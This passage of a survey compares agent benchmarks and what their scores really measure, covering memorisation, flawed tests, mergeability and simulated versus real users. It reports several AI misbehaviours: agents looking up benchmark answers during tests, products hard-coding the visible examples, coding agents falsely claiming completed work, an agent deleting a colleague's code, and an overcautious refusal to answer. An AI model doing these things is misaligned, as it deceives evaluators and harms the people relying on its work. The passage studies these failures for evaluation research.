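| The harness loads the selected skills automatically | 55.4% | 20.0 points |
| The agent chooses which of them to load | 51.2% | 15.8 |
| The choice also includes irrelevant skills | 43.5% | 8.1 |
| The agent searches the whole collection | 40.1% | 4.7 |
| The same, without the selected skills in the collection | 38.4% | 3.0 |
| No skills | 35.4% | 0 |

When Claude had to search for skills itself, it kept less than a quarter of their benefit, even though the collection contained the right ones. Removing those skills lowered its score by only another 1.7 points, so most of the loss came from failing to find and load useful skills that were available. Even when the agent only had to choose among the selected skills, it loaded all of them in 49% of runs. In the hardest condition, it loaded a skill in only 16% of runs, which explains why its score was so close to the score without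 skills.

Two weaker models did slightly worse in the hardest condition than they did with no skills. Kimi K2.5 passed 19.8% of tasks, down from 21.8%, and Qwen3.5-397B passed 19.7%, down from 20.5%. These differences are small, but loading irrelevant instructions uses up an agent's time and context.

Searching can still help if the agent adapts what it finds. When Claude first attempted the task, judged which skills had helped and then wrote a new one, its score rose from 40.1% to 48.2%. The Decoder reports that this worked mainly when the original search had found something relevant.

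### Events that arrive while the agent works

Most benchmarks pause while the agent thinks, but in *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) the clock keeps running. The benchmark has 800 tasks set on a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and taxis. A checker compares each of the agent's actions that changes something with the actions that a human annotator specified.

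The tasks fall into groups, three of which concern missing information or change:

- **Ambiguity.** The request is impossible, contradictory or open to several readings, and the agent should ask for clarification. One example is to schedule an hour of yoga at 6 p.m. on six consecutive days.
- **Adaptability.** Something happens that changes what the agent should do. The user is meeting a friend to view a property, and if she suggests another time or place, the agent has to update the calendar.
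- **Time.** The agent must act at the right moment. It messages colleagues to ask who is ordering the cab, and if nobody replies within three minutes, it orders one.

The table also includes ordinary tasks that require a long series of actions, such as changing the ages of many contacts. Each score is the percentage of tasks solved in a single attempt, and all the models date from 2025.

| Model | Ordinary actions | Ambiguity | Adaptability | Time |
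|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 31.9 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 52.7 | 39.6 | 30.2 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 69.2 | 51.9 | 40.4 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9 | 24.2 | 38.1 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 18.1 | 17.5 | 7.3 |

More reasoning improved GPT-5's results on every group of tasks in the table except the timed ones, where it lowered them. To find out why, Froger and colleagues reran the timed tasks without counting the time the model spent generating text. Scores rose from 0% to 34.4% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and from 8.1% to 26.7% for Claude 4 Sonnet. GPT-5 could therefore work out what to do in about a third of these tasks, but it acted too late. A faster server could raise its score without any change to the model.

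The timed comparison uses the same tasks throughout, so differences between tasks can't explain its results. Differences between columns are harder to interpret because each group contains different tasks. The lower adaptability scores could reflect difficulty with change or harder tasks.

### Requirements that arrive in stages

Users often add requirements after trying the first version of a program. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this with 61 tasks from 34 repositories. In one task, the user of a drawing program asks for a menu that creates connected shapes, and later wants the connecting lines to reroute when somebody drags a shape. The second version has to reroute the lines without breaking the menu.

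Twelve models attempted each task in three ways, all inside Claude Code and with the same final requirements and tests:

| How the requirements arrived | Average of 12 models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 40.3% | 59.0% |
| In stages | 51.6% | 68.9% |
| In stages, with reports of any failures | 64.1% | 72.1% |

Agents did better when the requirements arrived gradually. One likely reason is that they could concentrate on one part at a time. They also had more chances to work on the program, and the evaluation software skipped later requests that the program already satisfied, so agents could partly infer from the remaining requests what was still missing. The experiment does not separate the effects of these advantages. It also included only requirements that added to earlier ones, so it did not test what happens when a user withdraws one.

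Agents handled new information fairly well but were less good at keeping the whole program working. When a request contained information that had not been available before, they implemented the new behaviour on the first attempt in 77.3% of cases. But 11.4% of the requirements that had once passed failed a later check. When a stage failed, agents produced a fully correct program within two rounds of correction in only 15.4% of cases, partly because fixing the reported fault often left another requirement unmet.

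### Changes the agent has to notice

In the study by Feng and colleagues, the user announces every new requirement in a message. Changes in a shared repository can be less obvious, as when a colleague edits a file, a tool starts to require different arguments, or a test result goes out of date. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 120 changes of these and other kinds.

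To separate the effect of a change from the difficulty of the task, the researchers let the agent work normally up to a chosen point, where the software saved the files, the conversation and the state of the tools. The agent then continued from that point twice, once with the change and once without it. The researchers repeated this at nine points for each scenario. They also checked that every change mattered to the task and that the agent's tools still allowed a correct solution.

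The table shows five of the 17 systems. The last column is the share of successes in the unchanged continuation that were also successes after the change.

| System | Success, unchanged | Success after the change | Successes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 24.8% | 30.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.0% | 18.3% | 26.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8% | 16.1% | 26.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | 12.1% | 25.1% |
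| Kimi K2.6 | 20.5% | 8.0% | 34.6% |

An agent that succeeds once may fail on a second attempt from the same starting point, even if nothing changes. Huang and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. GPT-6 Astra's 30.2% should therefore be compared with the share of successes that would be repeated without any change, rather than with 100%. If the two continuations are independent attempts from the same state, that share would be at least 67.4%, because the first successes come disproportionately from easier cases. The loss is still large compared with this baseline.

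Success rates varied greatly with the kind of change. A case counted as a success only if both continuations succeeded or the agent had finished before the change. When a user had edited the code, Kimi K3 succeeded in 63.5% of cases and Claude Fable 5.1 in 60.8%. All 17 systems scored zero when a tool, permission or session changed in a way that made earlier calls invalid. They also scored zero when the evidence they had relied on described an earlier state of the project.

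In one run that the grader counted as a failure, a colleague added a function to Django, a web framework, while GPT-5.6 Sol was fixing a bug. The agent used the new function and then deleted it during the fix. All 39 original tests still passed, but most developers would agree that deleting a colleague's work is a failure.

A case from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, is more debatable. The agent regained access to up-to-date information about the task, then edited the code without consulting that source again. The patch passed the original checks, but the grader rejected it because the agent had not looked at the evidence again after the change and had edited more than the task allowed. The researchers' checks show that the task could be passed, but not that the agent could have known the grader required this second look. The score of zero for every system may therefore reflect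 the grader's strictness as well as the agents' weakness.

Outdated information in the conversation seems to be part of the problem. In a further experiment with five systems, the researchers first told the agent that something had changed, then also gave it a fresh view of the current state, and finally removed the conversation from before the change. Together these steps raised the combined success measure by 6.0 to 8.7 points, but no system exceeded 17.6%. Removing the old conversation helped most in four of the five systems. Raising the computing budget from 4 million to 16 million tokens per continuation added less than 0.3 points.

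## What a passing score on a coding benchmark shows

A patch can pass a benchmark's hidden tests because the agent worked out the fix, because its model reproduced the fix from training data, or because the tests missed a mistake. To tell these cases apart, researchers disguise the tasks, examine the tests, or ask the software's maintainers to review the patches.

### Disguising a familiar repository

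Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested how much agents rely on their models' familiarity with SWE-bench's popular repositories. They disguised the repositories behind SWE-bench Verified at four levels:

1. A language model rewords the problem statement, and an engineer checks that the meaning has not changed.
2. Software renames the repository's files, functions and classes. In Django, for example, "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite", and "Query" then becomes "Ledger" in other names too. The agent sees only the new names, and the software translates its commands back before running them.
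3. Functions and classes appear in a different order within their files.
4. A language model rewrites the code around the bug so that it looks different but behaves the same, bug included.

For the last two levels, the researchers ran the original tests on the disguised code. They kept a version only if the working features still worked and the bug was still there.

| Model | Original tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved | Increase in actions per task |
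|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 116% |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 76% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 81% |

Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The largest drop, for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, is not comparable with the others because that model attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation. The new names caused most of the decline. On their own, they lowered the other three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the problem statement lowered one of those models' scores by 2.0 points and left the other two unchanged.

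More than 80% of the additional actions went into exploring the repository. On one Django bug, the agent needed 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, but produced the same patch both times.

A disguise could also lower scores for reasons unrelated to memory. "LedgerSuite" is a poor name for a set of database queries, and it might slow down even a developer who had never seen Django. Chen and colleagues therefore gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks based on issues that appeared after the model's release. The model cannot have memorized the answers to these tasks, so the disguise should noticeably lower its score on them only if it makes the tasks themselves harder.

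| GPT-5.4-mini | Solved, original | Solved, disguised | Increase in actions | Increase in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% | 76% | 255% |
| Newer issues | 17.3% | 17.3% | 8% | 22% |

The agent's score on the newer issues did not change, although its cost rose slightly. This is good evidence that memory explains much of the drop on SWE-bench Verified, but the control is small. The agent solved only 19 of the 110 tasks (17.3%). The disguise removed about a quarter of the successes on SWE-bench Verified, and the same proportional loss here would have been four or five tasks, which chance could hide. The cost also rose much less than on SWE-bench Verified, which also supports memory as an explanation.

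The experiment doesn't distinguish between remembering a particular fix and knowing a famous project well. Knowing Django's layout helps anyone who works on Django, but it doesn't help an agent work on a company's private code.

### Models that can recite the answers

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) tested whether models had memorized the answers. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the developers' fix and the hidden tests, then spent 15 turns trying to elicit memorized details from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash. Another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much information.

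All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the ID of a Django task, produced the corrected pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word. OpenAI published examples without a count, so the probe shows that each model had seen some of the tasks but not how many.

Chen and colleagues tested models for prior exposure to benchmark tasks. Human experts revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, without showing it the repository, and noted when its answers contained facts they had not yet supplied. Every model showed clear signs of prior exposure on more than 65% of the tasks. That figure includes cases where the model named the right file or function, which someone who knows the project could sometimes guess. On more than 18% of the tasks, the models recalled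 parts of the patch or the tests, which are much harder to guess.

A model that can recite an answer doesn't necessarily use it, but GPT-5.2 probably did in an example from OpenAI. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for and an agent could hardly have worked out from the task. While working on it, GPT-5.2 wrote that this parameter had perhaps been added around version 4.1 of Django.

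### Tests that reject correct patches

OpenAI audited the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. In another 26, the tests checked behaviour that the description did not mention, and the remaining 7 had other faults.

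One of the tasks involves pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of Python code. A user had complained that it ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value to expect, such as text, and wanted the diagrams to show them. The developers' fix included a new helper function named "get_annotation", which the user's report does not mention, and their test file imports it by name. An agent could write a patch that draws every diagram correctly and still fail, because the test file stops with an import error if no function has that name.

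In a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the developers fixed three issues with one change. The description given to the agent covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

The 59.4% applies to a sample of tasks that a strong model often failed, and such a sample naturally contains many faulty tests. The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, though the 362 tasks outside the sample may contain further faults. If nobody could pass the 82 tasks without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6%.

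By June 2026, models had scored well above 84%. DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified. It therefore failed about 25 tasks and must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones. It may have remembered the answers or guessed what the tests required, and some of the tasks may have been very hard rather than impossible. In any case, a rise from 84% to 95% on this benchmark is weak evidence of greater skill at repairing software. OpenAI stopped reporting its own scores on the benchmark in February 2026.

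### Tests that accept wrong patches

A test suite can also be too lenient. To find the wrong patches described earlier, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o write more tests and ran them on both the developers' fix and the agent's patch. When the results differed, two of the researchers examined the code. They found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Many of the scoring errors came instead from the software that reads the test logs. For example, when Django's log split a test's entry across two lines, the software could mistake a comment for the test's name.

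In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched more aggressively for faulty patches and found far more of them. In their method, GPT-5 first writes tests for code that the fix affects but the original tests never run. It then writes deliberately wrong patches that still pass the tests, and adds new tests to catch them. The researchers ran the strengthened tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones, taken from the 30 leading agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of these patches, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

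In one example, the task is to make Django send a password to a database program through an environment variable, which can only contain text. The developers' fix converts the password to text first. The original test uses a password that is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. They fail if someone has stored the password as a number.

A user with a numeric password would call this a bug. But the request is about how to pass the password, so a reviewer could object that a numeric test checks something the agent wasn't asked to do. Stricter tests catch more mistakes but can also enforce one developer's choices. The researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found that their new tests did this in 53 of them. They corrected those tests before calculating the 19.8%. If the new tests for those tasks are left out entirely, the share of rejected patches is 15.2%.

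Of 100 rejected patches examined by hand, 47 had wrong logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others.

Lenient and overly strict tests push a score in opposite directions. Let q be the share of tasks for which the agent writes a correct patch, r the share of correct patches that the tests reject, and a the share of wrong patches that they accept. Then

score = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)a

Suppose an agent writes correct patches for 75% of tasks, and the tests reject 10% of correct patches and accept 30% of wrong ones. Correct patches contribute 67.5 percentage points to its score and wrong ones contribute 7.5, for a total of 75%. The score matches the agent's true success rate because the two kinds of test error cancel out, but one in ten of its passing patches is wrong. A very strong agent writes few wrong patches, so wrongly accepted patches add almost nothing to its score. Its score is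 then limited by how often the tests reject correct patches, and even an agent that never makes a mistake would score only 90% on these tests.

### A newer benchmark with similar faults

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. OpenAI had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model could recite a complete fix. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months.

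OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and two groups reviewed them. Coding agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark. The true figure could be higher because the reviewers saw only the flagged tasks.

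Some task descriptions leave out requirements that the tests enforce, and others point the agent towards the wrong behaviour. Real requests are often just as incomplete, but users don't judge the result with a fixed set of tests written for someone else's solution. Some tests also demand one particular implementation, while others check too little.

The last of these faults was the engineers' most common choice for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents found it in 4.1%. *SWE-ABS* suggests that it is more common. On a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the strengthened tests lowered agents' scores by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified. At least one agent had passed each of the 150 tasks, so the figure may not hold for the whole benchmark, but a benchmark can still be much harder for agents without having better tests.

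Both benchmarks take their tests from pull requests, and OpenAI traces many of the faults to this. Developers write such tests to confirm one particular change, so they have no reason to allow for other solutions. They often write them after a long discussion that the agent never sees. Collecting newer tasks in the same way reduces contamination for a while but doesn't improve the tests.

### What maintainers would merge

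In a study from March 2026, METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 patches by AI agents. The patches were for scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They covered 95 tasks and came from five models, ranging in age from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers, and METR didn't tell them which patches were which.

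The projects had merged all 47 human patches, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them in the study. METR treats this as the most an agent could reasonably achieve and divides the agents' merge rates by it. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 60% of tasks, and the maintainers would merge its patches on 30%. The adjusted merge rate is 30/68, or 44%, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 16. Across the five models, the average gap between test scores and merge rates was 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after. Even with the adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the patches that passed.

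The adjustment assumes that whatever led the maintainers to reject a third of the human patches affects AI patches in the same proportion. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which are part of their own projects. That could have raised the 68% acceptance rate for human patches and made the agents look worse by comparison.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests:

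- The patch did not properly fix the problem.
- It fixed the problem but broke other code.
- The code was of poor quality, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards.

The first two are mistakes that better tests could catch, so they support the finding that many tests are too lenient. But functional tests cannot detect poor code quality. The mix of reasons for rejection also varied by model. Claude Opus 4 was accepted hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were now only about quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

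METR does not conclude that agents are unable to write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after getting comments, and better instructions might prevent many of the complaints about quality. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks. They also ignored missing tests, which made the review more lenient. The gap varied widely between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. METR found weak signs that merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but this depended on which models it included. It suggests that the gap may help explain why AI slowed developers down in its early-2025 trial.

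### Why two audits disagree about rejected patches

METR also checked whether the tests had rejected good patches. Its maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 issues and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of those issues (3.7%). This seems hard to reconcile with the serious faults OpenAI found in 59.4% of the tasks it audited.

Much of the difference comes from how each organisation chose its sample. Suppose 16% of a benchmark's tasks have tests that no correct patch can pass. An agent that fails half of the sound tasks will fail 58 of every 100 tasks, and 28% of its failures will be on faulty tasks. A stronger agent that fails a tenth of the sound tasks will fail about 24 of every 100, and 66% of its failures will be on faulty tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing over 64 attempts, so its sample resembles the stronger agent's failures. METR's sample came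 from a pilot and a later check, and its study included weaker models that made many ordinary mistakes.

OpenAI's engineers checked whether a task's tests or description were seriously flawed, while METR's maintainers judged whether a given patch was good enough to merge. A task with flawed tests can still receive a bad patch.

Finally, METR's sample of 27 issues is very small and was not chosen at random. Even in a random sample of that size, one wrongly rejected patch (3.7%) would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%, so the two results can both be right. The rate matters because METR's main analysis assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. Correcting for a rate of 3.7% hardly changes the result, but a much higher rate would narrow the gap between test scores and merge rates.

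### Passing the examples but not the task

Users who commission a program often supply a few examples of what it should do. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) recreates this situation by asking coding agents to build or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific papers or one that proves theorems. In ten tasks, the coding agent starts with only a written requirement. It can test its work on two example cases and receives a score for each attempt. The researchers then run the finished agent on six hidden cases.

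Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attempted these ten tasks in October 2026. In 11 of the 50 runs, the product scored at least 90 out of 100 on the example cases, but these 11 products averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One of them had the two examples written directly into its code.

The hidden cases deliberately cover parts of the requirement that the visible examples leave out. A low score on them can therefore mean that the agent never built those parts, rather than that it tuned its product to the examples. In five other tasks, the coding agent has to improve an existing agent's benchmark score. These tasks allow a fairer comparison because their visible and hidden cases come from the same pool. The improved versions gained an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the hidden ones. Some drop in the gain is normal because the researchers kept the version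 with the best visible score, and luck usually contributes to the best score.

Luck is only part of the explanation. On one of these benchmarks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was improving an agent and wrote scripts for the kinds of tasks it could see, using keywords to choose between them. The agent's score rose 59.4 points on the visible cases and fell 15.1 on the hidden ones.

Many of the products built from scratch did not work at all. Of 270 hidden trials that the researchers traced, 58.1% failed basic checks, nearly always because the program crashed or ran out of time. Reading the code would not have revealed this. When the weakest model was excluded, a language model that reviewed the code gave similar average scores to products that scored zero on the hidden cases (44.2) and to the rest (45.8). In 6 of 42 reports, the coding agents claimed that work was complete when the records showed otherwise.

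Results from a single run can be unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 on three attempts to add the same features to a tutoring program. Another reason for caution is that a language model graded most of the hidden cases. But the gap between visible and hidden cases persisted when the researchers raised the time limit from 600 to 1,500 seconds per case. With the longer limit, the products averaged 70.3 on the visible cases and 31.5 on the hidden ones.

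### Shortcuts in the logs

A score records whether an agent reached the expected result, and the log of its actions shows how. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on nine benchmarks for coding, science, web browsing and customer service, in a total of 21,730 runs. They used a language model to help inspect the logs from four of the benchmarks.

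Some agents searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets, and looked up the answer instead of doing the task. Like contamination, where the training data includes benchmark answers, this inflates the score. But the cheating happens during the test, so a model trained on clean data can still do it. Blocking access to the benchmark's pages would prevent it.

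The logs also showed failures that were more serious than their scores indicate. An agent that books a flight with the wrong credit card gets the same zero as one that books nothing, although a customer would much prefer no booking. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes followed a web research benchmark's instruction not to guess so cautiously that it gave no answer even after finding the right information.

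Kapoor and colleagues also found a mistake in their own set-up, where benchmark data had leaked into a harness they used for airline customer service. They had not detected the leak from the scores alone, and they had to discard the harness's results after paying for the runs.

### Grading for mergeability

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode, a benchmark that mainly tries to measure whether a maintainer would merge a patch (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Maintainers of open-source projects wrote the grading criteria. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark grades each patch with hidden tests and a list of criteria that covers correct behaviour, damage to existing features, clean style and the project's conventions.

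Models scored much lower on FrontierCode than on older benchmarks. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, but 29.3% on FrontierCode's Diamond set, according to DataNorth. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives FrontierCode scores of 13.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.7% for GPT-5.5. Stricter grading explains only part of the difference, because the tasks are also harder. METR's study better isolates the effect of grading, because it applied both standards to the same patches.

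Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has more demanding tasks and grading than version 1.1. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code. The tasks come from more projects and now include security fixes and speed improvements.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
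| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

These six models scored within 8 points of one another on version 1.1, but almost 22 points separate the highest and lowest scores on version 2.0. Models that perform similarly on one set of tasks can therefore differ more on larger tasks with stricter grading. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0, the best result in the company's comparison.

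A score of 49.1% is an average across patches, not the share of patches that maintainers would merge. A patch that fails any blocking criterion gets zero, and any other patch earns a weighted score for the criteria it meets. The share of patches that pass every blocking criterion is therefore at least 49.1%, and is higher if any of those patches lose points on other criteria.

Written criteria should make grading more consistent than it was in METR's reviews, where maintainers rejected a third of the patches that their own projects had once merged. The criteria can still reflect one maintainer's taste. Cognition wants the benchmark to test whether agents respect unstated constraints. This is fair when an agent can infer the constraint from the surrounding code. Otherwise, agents lose points for missing requirements they could not have known about, which is the fault OpenAI found in the older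 benchmarks.

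## Simulated customers, shops and websites compared with real ones

A benchmark with a sound grader can still give misleading results if its simulated customers don't behave like real ones. The most direct check is a paired design, in which the researcher replaces only the simulated part with its real counterpart and keeps the agent, tasks and grader the same. As in a perturbation test, any consistent difference in the results then comes from the part that changed, but real people also introduce disturbances that no tester thought of.

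### The same tasks with 451 people as customers

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (March 2026) applied this design to 165 of τ-bench's shop and airline tasks. The 451 participants, all US residents, read a customer's instructions and then played that customer in a chat with the agent, GPT-5.2. Three people attempted each task, for a total of 495 conversations. The researchers also had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

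The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that simulated people, reaching 77.8% with the easiest one. Luck may have raised that figure a little, since it is the highest of many results, but the margin of error on the human figure is only about 4 points. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate people than it did with real people, which the researchers attribute to those models' trouble following complicated instructions.

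The simulated customers were more polite than people and wrote in fuller sentences. The table compares people with GPT-4o.

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

An invented example shows why this could make the agent's job easier. A person returning a lamp might begin with "hi need to return a lamp". A simulated customer is more likely to write "Hello! I'd like to return the desk lamp from order 48213. My name is Ana Ruiz, my ZIP code is 60614, and I'd like the refund on my original card, please." The agent has to ask the person for their name, order and refund method, and each question is a chance for a misunderstanding. The simulated customer has already provided almost everything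 the agent needs. In one of the study's real conversations, a person took eight turns to return an air purifier, and GPT-4o took three.

Sounding human and producing realistic scores are separate achievements. To measure the second, the researchers sorted the tasks into groups by difficulty and calculated

calibration error = Σ (share of tasks in group b) × |success with simulated users in b − success with people in b|

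The absolute value matters because errors in opposite directions can cancel in an overall average. If a simulator makes half of the tasks 20 points too easy and the other half 20 points too hard, the average is right but the calibration error is 20 points. Comparing one batch of participants with another gave an error of 8.1 points, so a simulator is unlikely to have a lower error than that.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched that figure, although its conversations differed from people's in most other respects. It scored 60.3 out of 100 on an index that combines behaviour, task outcomes and ratings of the agent, while people scored 92.7 when compared with other people. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 on the index, but its calibration error was 17.2 points.

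Telling a simulator to act more like a person did not solve the problem. For 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

### When the customer and the grader disagree

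The success rates above come from τ-bench's automatic grader. The participants also said whether the agent had completed their task, and their answers were largely unrelated to the grader's. They judged 127 of the 180 runs that the grader failed (70.6%) to be successes, and about a third of the 315 runs it passed to be failures or only partial successes. In some of that third, the agent may have correctly refused a request, since the grader had usually given it full marks when participants said that a shop or airline rule had prevented success.

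The grader requires one exact final state of the database, so it can reject a solution that a customer would accept. But a customer sees only the conversation and may not notice that the agent changed the wrong record or broke a rule. The participants also had no money at stake, which may have made their answers more generous. These answers therefore do not show that the grader was wrong in 70.6% of the runs it failed. The 14-point gap between people and the easiest simulator is in the grader's score, and the gap in the quality of service could be larger or smaller.

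Language models' ratings were also poor substitutes for people's. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-step scale, but was slightly less likely than people to mark the task as completed.

### What role-play leaves out

The participants were pretending to be customers. A real customer with a broken lamp knows what is wrong with it and cares about the refund, whereas a participant has to remember a paragraph of instructions and may skip part of it. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, all from τ-bench's shop. In the conversations with people, the user was mainly responsible for 62.2% of the failures and the agent for 24.5%. In those with simulated users, the user was mainly responsible for 40.0% and the agent for 48.9%.

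Part of the agent's lower score with people may therefore come from participants' mistakes. Real customers also make mistakes, but probably different ones. The March study reduced this problem by having GPT-5 screen out careless conversations. But in a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had considered acceptable.

The study is also narrow. It covers two kinds of customer service, and 89% of the participants spoke English as their main language. People talked to only one agent. When the researchers paired five of the simulators with a different agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the simulators' ranking stayed roughly the same, but no people talked to that agent.

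### Which customers simulators represent worst

Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They tested an older agent, GPT-4o, on 18 shop tasks. To choose the tasks, they ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks for each number of successes from 0 to 5. The simulated success rate on the chosen tasks was therefore 50%.

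The table shows results for participants aged 18 to 34, with about 40 people in each group. The American participants were white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error of simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
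| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The difference in success between speakers of the two American dialects was statistically significant, but the differences between countries were not. Across all ages, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people over 55, where the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people.

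A benchmark with one standard simulated customer would not show this gap. The agent's 50% success rate with the simulated customer almost equals its rate with speakers of Standard American English, but is about 11 points higher than its rate with the other group. The match for Standard American English speakers is partly a coincidence, because errors at different levels of difficulty cancelled out. The calibration error for that group was 11.7 points.

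The calibration errors are probably overestimates. With 40 participants, there are only about 27 conversations at each difficulty level, so chance alone would produce an error of roughly 7 points. Comparisons between groups of similar size are more reliable than the individual figures.

Chance also affects the study's finding that simulation underestimates success on the hardest tasks. American participants succeeded in 30.8% of the tasks that had failed in all five simulated runs. But a task that the agent solves one time in five has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so some of these tasks were easier than five failures suggested. A sixth simulated run would probably also have produced some successes.

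The choice of simulator also affects an agent's success rate. On all 115 shop tasks, GPT-4o's success rate was 67.0% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. If developers tested two agents with different simulators, a difference of this size could be mistaken for real progress.

### Simulators trained on human conversations

Most simulated customers are general-purpose assistants told to play a role. Developers train these assistants to be helpful and clear, but real customers often aren't. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, instead trained a 9-billion-parameter simulator on the human side of real conversations. Some of the data included people's explanations of why they had written each message. The researchers then rewarded the simulator for showing 13 behaviours common among real users, such as giving incomplete answers or gradually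 changing a request.

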